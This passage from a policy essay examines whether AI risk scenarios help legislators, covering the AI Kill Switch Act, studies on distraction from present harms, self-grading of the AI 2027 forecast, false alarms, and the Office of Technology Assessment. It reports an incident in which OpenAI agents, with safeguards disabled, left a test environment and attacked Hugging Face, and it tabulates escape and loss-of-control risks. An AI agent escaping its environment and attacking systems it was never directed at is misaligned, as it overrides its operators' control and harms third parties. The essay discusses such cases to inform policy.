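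Until then, he wants Congress to work around the veto. It could pass measures that both parties support, add funding for the federal testing centre to a bill the president can't easily refuse, question nominees for AI posts, and make company staff testify under oath. Hearings look especially useful after the events of 2026 because they don't need the president's signature and the companies have chosen for themselves how much to disclose.

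Lieu, the other sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, makes the same case for preparation, writing that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The history of the USA PATRIOT Act supports his argument. Congress passed it within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and did not end the bulk collection of phone records until 2015. An earlier draft might have been narrower, but many of the Act's surveillance powers were proposals that officials had wanted before the attacks, and having a text ready makes a law quicker to pass whether or not the text is good.

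The shutdown power in Lieu and Moran's draft would have been little use on 16 July, because an official can't order a company to switch off an agent without knowing whose it is. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it, and the public did not find out for another five days. Trahan's proposals would have been more likely to help, because they include a duty to report a loss of control and give outside assessors access to models still in testing.

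## Whether debating future scenarios helps or hinders action now

Lieu and Moran had a draft of the AI Kill Switch Act before the public heard of the Hugging Face intrusion. They were legislating for a future scenario, a described course of events involving AI systems more capable than today's. Critics of scenario work complain that it takes attention from harms AI is already causing, that nobody can check whether a scenario is right, and that false alarms damage the credibility of the people who raise them. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a scenario could be easy to check and still waste a legislature's time.

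### Whether scenarios crowd out present harms

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial alongside a Washington Post article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* repeated the complaint and accused AI executives of pointing to possible threats to shift attention from current harm.

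Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about existential risk distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read either no headlines or five on a single topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

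Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the second experiment, though, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause the immediate harms than the existential ones.

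Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Reading five headlines in one sitting may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. Legislatures must also choose which bills to vote on, whereas survey respondents can rate every risk as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

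Studies of what legislators discuss give little sign that extinction has displaced other topics. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, while the others covered regulation in general and the views of industry insiders. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the industry group Chamber of Progress, examined 28 hearings from that year and found that Congress moved over the year from discussing a new federal agency towards specific harms and remedies. The group would probably welcome this shift.

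State legislatures seem to give extreme scenarios less attention than researchers do. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research papers on AI risks. Misinformation appeared at similar rates, in 44 percent of the committee reports and 46 percent of the relevant papers, but the committees gave significantly less attention to severe but unlikely dangers.

The laws that legislatures have passed also count against the complaint. In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had approved it 409–2. Congress has still passed nothing on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. In California, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, several of them about deepfakes. Most bills fail whatever their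 subject. The 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) passed four of the 365 AI-related bills its members proposed.

Competition for legislative time between frontier safety and bills on present harms may have become more serious since July 2026, because incidents have pushed frontier safety up the agenda and floor time is short. But critics who say that frontier safety work displaces those bills should now count unauthorised cyberattacks as a present harm.

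AlgorithmWatch's suspicion about motives fits executives' public statements better than their companies' lobbying. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the bill most clearly based on catastrophic scenarios. An industry can use scenarios to make its products sound powerful and still fight the rules those scenarios inspire. In a related complaint, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that artificial general intelligence was close wanted to slow AI down, but sped it up by accepting the industry's hype.

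Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction doesn't hold people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that the public becomes more concerned when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months later, when Coxon resigned, a warning about extinction did reach a huge audience.

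### Whether anyone can check a scenario

*AI 2027* is a good test of the second complaint because its predictions are unusually specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and three others. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That is stronger than what they claimed, since their release announcement said they were "highly uncertain". In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

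People can easily underestimate how much added detail lowers a scenario's probability. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, there is only an 11 percent chance that all ten will happen. But a law can be useful even if only one of them does. For example, a duty to report escaped AI agents is useful if an agent escapes, whether or not the other nine steps happen.

In February 2026, its authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The individual results varied widely:

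- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The actual score was 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central version of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
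- OpenBrain was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors put the real lead among American companies at two months at most.

At 65 percent of the forecast pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecast was too fast, but even on the slower schedule, a legislature that takes two years to make a law would have little time to spare.

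By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of that increase may come from a change of method, since the project dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when the coding score had fallen far short. The project also admitted that China's government had not merged the country's AI projects by then, as the scenario had predicted, and that its biggest numerical error was about how much the public cared about AI, at least according to the survey it had chosen.

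The authors graded themselves. They chose the quantities and how to combine them, and a different method in February would have given 75 or 84 percent instead of 65. There is no agreed way to measure one of the quantities, how much AI speeds up research. In a discussion published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this quantity scored low mostly because of a change of mind about the level of the speed-up, not how fast it was growing. But the authors published their calculations, so a sceptic can redo them.

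The claims that matter most for policy are the hardest to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that benchmark scores and revenue can be checked, but nobody can grade a claim about whether a model has the right aims until something goes wrong. A successful warning can also make its own forecast untestable. The AI Futures Project now says its dates assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. If Congress imposed a pause, a missed date would no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

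Forecasters outside the project have made mistakes in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey whose respondents expected faster progress than occurred. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81 percent, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

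Individual forecasts have also erred in both directions. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster considered their own January prediction about time horizons clearly too conservative by early March. A legislature therefore can't correct for expert error by assuming that experts always overestimate, or always underestimate, the pace of AI progress.

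A government can ask for forecasts whose mistakes would show early. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable claim, set out what would have to happen beforehand, and gave it about a 6 percent chance. The same standard should apply to forecasts of slow change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that where safety matters, organisations adopt AI decades after researchers invent it, citing a sepsis prediction tool that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A government that waits because it expects slow adoption is relying on this scenario, and it could check each year whether adoption is still slow.

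### What false alarms cost

Leicht (2024) makes the third complaint in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. He argues that advocates have to describe frightening possibilities to win strict rules for systems that don't exist. Careful organisations add that any one of these possibilities is unlikely, but busy politicians remember only the frightening part. When the disaster doesn't arrive, they trust the next warning less. Leicht says this happened with biological weapons, where advocates left some officials with an exaggerated sense of urgency and lost credibility when studies suggested that the current risk was limited.

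In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said people had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. The grading of *AI 2027* confirms that he was right about the close race. But the scenario didn't have AI taking over research until 2027, so events in August 2025 could not have refuted it. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* noted that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's existing trend. Sacks also hedged, writing that "this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

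Leicht's essay listed three kinds of technology that did not yet exist when people began proposing rules for them: models that could assist large-scale cyberattacks, models that made bioterrorism easier, and agents that could deceive or escape their users. He thought the risks were real and disputed only the timing. The table shows how those risks, and some others that critics called speculative, stood two years later.

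| Risk | Around 2023–24 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that escape their users | On Leicht's list | Observed: OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face |
| Models that assist large cyberattacks | On Leicht's list | Observed: Anthropic reported in 2025 that state-backed Chinese hackers had used its model against about 30 organisations |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly theory | Partly observed: METR estimates a large effect at Anthropic, but nobody has shown a self-sustaining loop |
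| Models that make bioterrorism easier | On Leicht's list | Unresolved: tests can't rule it out, and there is no known attack |
| An AI that people can't shut down | Hypothetical | Unobserved |
| Human extinction caused by AI | Hypothetical | Unobserved |

In 2023, people could call it speculative that an AI agent would hack a company nobody had told it to attack. By the end of 2026, such an attack had been reported, and fewer dangers were still speculative. This doesn't make the remaining ones likely. In the reported incident, OpenAI had turned its safeguards off for a test, and people regained control. Newport still insisted in September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could build a superintelligent system.

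Warnings about future scenarios seem to have damaged the credibility of AI safety, but only temporarily. In a September 2025 interview for Lawfare, Kevin Frazier observed that people in Congress no longer necessarily talked about the probability of doom, though the administration's AI plan still covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A year later, Fortune (2026) described Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who agree on very little, as both taking up a warning about extinction. On 9 September, OpenAI urged members of Congress to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. If earlier alarms had permanently discredited the subject, politicians would have been less willing to return to it. We can't observe whether they would have acted sooner without those alarms.

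Leicht admitted that his argument assumed a fairly smooth path, with medium-sized harms appearing before catastrophic ones. The events of 2026 fit that assumption, so advocates who had waited would have had real incidents to point to, but also fewer bills. Leicht recommended building expert institutions first, and the American one he praised, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still has no statute establishing it.

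In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht criticises groups that promote politically hopeless proposals and assume that some dramatic event will make them popular. Wiblin wants people to prepare for such an event, but he doesn't advise simply waiting for it. He also wants Congress to pass what it can now, so the two agree more than they seem to. They differ over how much effort should go into laws that only a disaster would make possible.

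### What legislators can get from a scenario

A statute has to define the danger it covers, and the definition of a new danger starts as a scenario that someone has described. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a frontier model that helps people make biological weapons, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Researchers had described all three long before California wrote them into law. Some members of Congress have begun to seek definitions too. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a bipartisan group of four senators who called for analysis of how likely artificial general intelligence is and how large its risks would be, followed by a policy framework based on the answers.

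Drafting a law around a badly chosen scenario produces a bad definition of what must be reported. California's drafters imagined a loss of control that killed or injured someone, so their reporting duty didn't cover an agent that broke into another company without hurting anyone. A few officials could have found the gap in an afternoon by working through a scenario in which an agent leaves a test and attacks another company's servers. They would have had to ask who must report the attack, to whom, and how the victim would learn whose agent it was.

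Governments already use exercises like this for other emergencies. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with 12 states in which a new strain of influenza spread from China and killed a simulated 586,000 Americans. The organisers found that the department's legal powers to lead the response were insufficient and conflicted with each other. When they finished their report in January 2020, Covid-19 was spreading and nobody had fixed the problem. The exercise exposed the missing powers, but a legislature still needed the time and the will to grant them.

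Discussing scenarios can also lead legislators to draft bills early. Lieu signed the 2023 statement that ranked AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that he was still concerned a year later. By July 2026 he had a shutdown bill ready. He also addressed current problems during that time, and members of Congress often discuss both. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Min, describes an April 2026 roundtable where members raised pornographic deepfakes and federal workers' use of chatbots alongside their fears of destruction.

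Congress once had its own office for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to get technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch or industry. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The staff set out policy options and their likely consequences but did not recommend one. They produced about 750 reports.

Some reports by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment were about events that had never happened. For a 1979 report on nuclear war, the office commissioned a fictional account of Charlottesville, Virginia, a city that escapes the bombs and fills with refugees. The office argued that the effects that could not be calculated were at least as important as those that could. In 1988 it warned of a significant probability that the software for a proposed missile defence system would fail catastrophically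 in its first real battle, when there would be no chance to learn from the mistake.

The office's influence is easier to trace in its work on technology that already existed. In 1983 it reported that research did not establish the validity of lie detectors for screening employees. Congress had this evidence when it barred most private employers from using them in 1988. The nuclear war report may have informed many people, but no law depended on it so clearly.

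After winning control of Congress, Republicans closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. The Government Accountability Office has done some technology assessment since then and expanded the work in 2019. A revived office would need to work faster than the original, whose full studies could take two years.
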